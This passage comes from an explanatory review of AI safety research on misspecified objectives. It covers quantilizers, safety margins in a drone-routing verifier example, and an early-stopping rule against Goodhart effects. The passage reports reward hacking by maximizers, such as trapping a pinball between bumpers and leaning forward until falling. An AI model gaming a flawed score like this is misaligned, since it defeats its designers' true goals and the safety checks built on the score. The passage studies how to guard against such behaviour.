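Carey tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks, each with a flawed score and a separate measure of what the designer wanted. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. Carey compared them with systems that imitated all the demonstrations and with systems trained to maximize the flawed score.

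| Task | Flawed score | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished | Somewhat worse |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better when drawing from the top 1%, otherwise similar |
| Play video pinball without a known trick | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

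The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks but clearly beat plain imitation on only one. A likely reason, from *When to use quantilization*, is that quantilization is best when some fairly common actions are much better than average, and imitation is best otherwise. The learned quantilizers were also only approximations, so their results could fall short of the theoretical guarantee.

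That guarantee applies when the score may greatly overstate a policy's quality but can understate it only by a limited amount. This fits hidden safety failures well, since a cheap controller may turn out to be disastrous but is unlikely to have enormous hidden benefits. Among Carey's tasks, only pinball met the condition, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation there. The experiments covered three small tasks with five training runs per method and involved no verifier, so they are weak evidence about power grids.

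Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 for planning with learned world models, a use closer to guaranteed-safe AI. The planner in *Back on Track* uses a related idea, drawing its candidates from around an existing policy.

### Safety margins

Instead of accepting lower pay, the drone's developers could demand a lower crash risk than they need. If they set the verifier's limit at 0.5% instead of 1%, the maximizer can send only 3.8% of trips by route B. It then earns 10.15 per trip, and the true crash risk is 0.77%, within the real limit of 1%. The satisficer with a threshold of 10 earned more on average, but 73% of its choices were unsafe.

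The margin works because the model assigns route B a higher risk than route A, even though it underestimates the difference. Any limit between 0.4% and about 0.56% would have been enough. Murray's repair for rounding errors is also a margin, but it is better supported because he calculates how large it has to be.

A margin doesn't help if the model leaves out the danger entirely. If the model gave both routes a risk of 0.4%, any limit that allowed route A would also allow route B. The maximizer would send every trip by route B and crash on 10% of them. A quantilizer based on cautious human dispatchers would still avoid most of that risk. It makes sense to use a margin and a quantilizer together, because the margin covers dangers that the model underestimates and the reference distribution covers some of those it leaves out.

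### Stopping the search early

Maier and colleagues also suggested stopping optimization early, but doubted that anyone could find the right point in advance. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues show how to find that point if developers know roughly how wrong their score is.

The score and the true goal can be treated as two directions in the space of possible behaviour. If the angle between them is zero, they rank all policies identically. A larger angle allows more disagreement. Optimizing the score usually improves both at first. When the optimizer reaches a limit on what policies can do, it has to turn and move along that limit, which may raise the score while worsening performance on the true goal.

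Suppose the developers know that the angle is at most θ. They should stop when

(gain in score) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (largest possible gain per unit of change).

The change in behaviour is the difference between how the old and new policies distribute their actions across states. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so the developers stop when each unit of change improves the score by less than half of the largest possible amount. Until then, the policy cannot have got worse at any true goal within 30 degrees of the score, but continuing past that point could make it worse at one or more of them.

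Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. Most of the cases didn't need this protection, but the rule stops as soon as further optimization might reduce the reward under any possible true goal.

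The guarantee depends on θ. If the real angle is larger than the developers believe, the result can be as bad as with ordinary optimization. Developers can estimate θ if they have an expensive but reliable way to judge policies, such as expert review. Such an estimate is plausible for many everyday tasks, but much harder to get when the difference between the score and the true goal is a rare catastrophe that no expert has thought of.

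The rule also protects average reward rather than a limit on risk. In the drone example, each extra trip by route B adds 4 to the pay, so the gain per unit of change never falls. The rule would let the optimizer continue to the verifier's limit of 23%, past the 6.25% at which the true crash risk reaches 1%.
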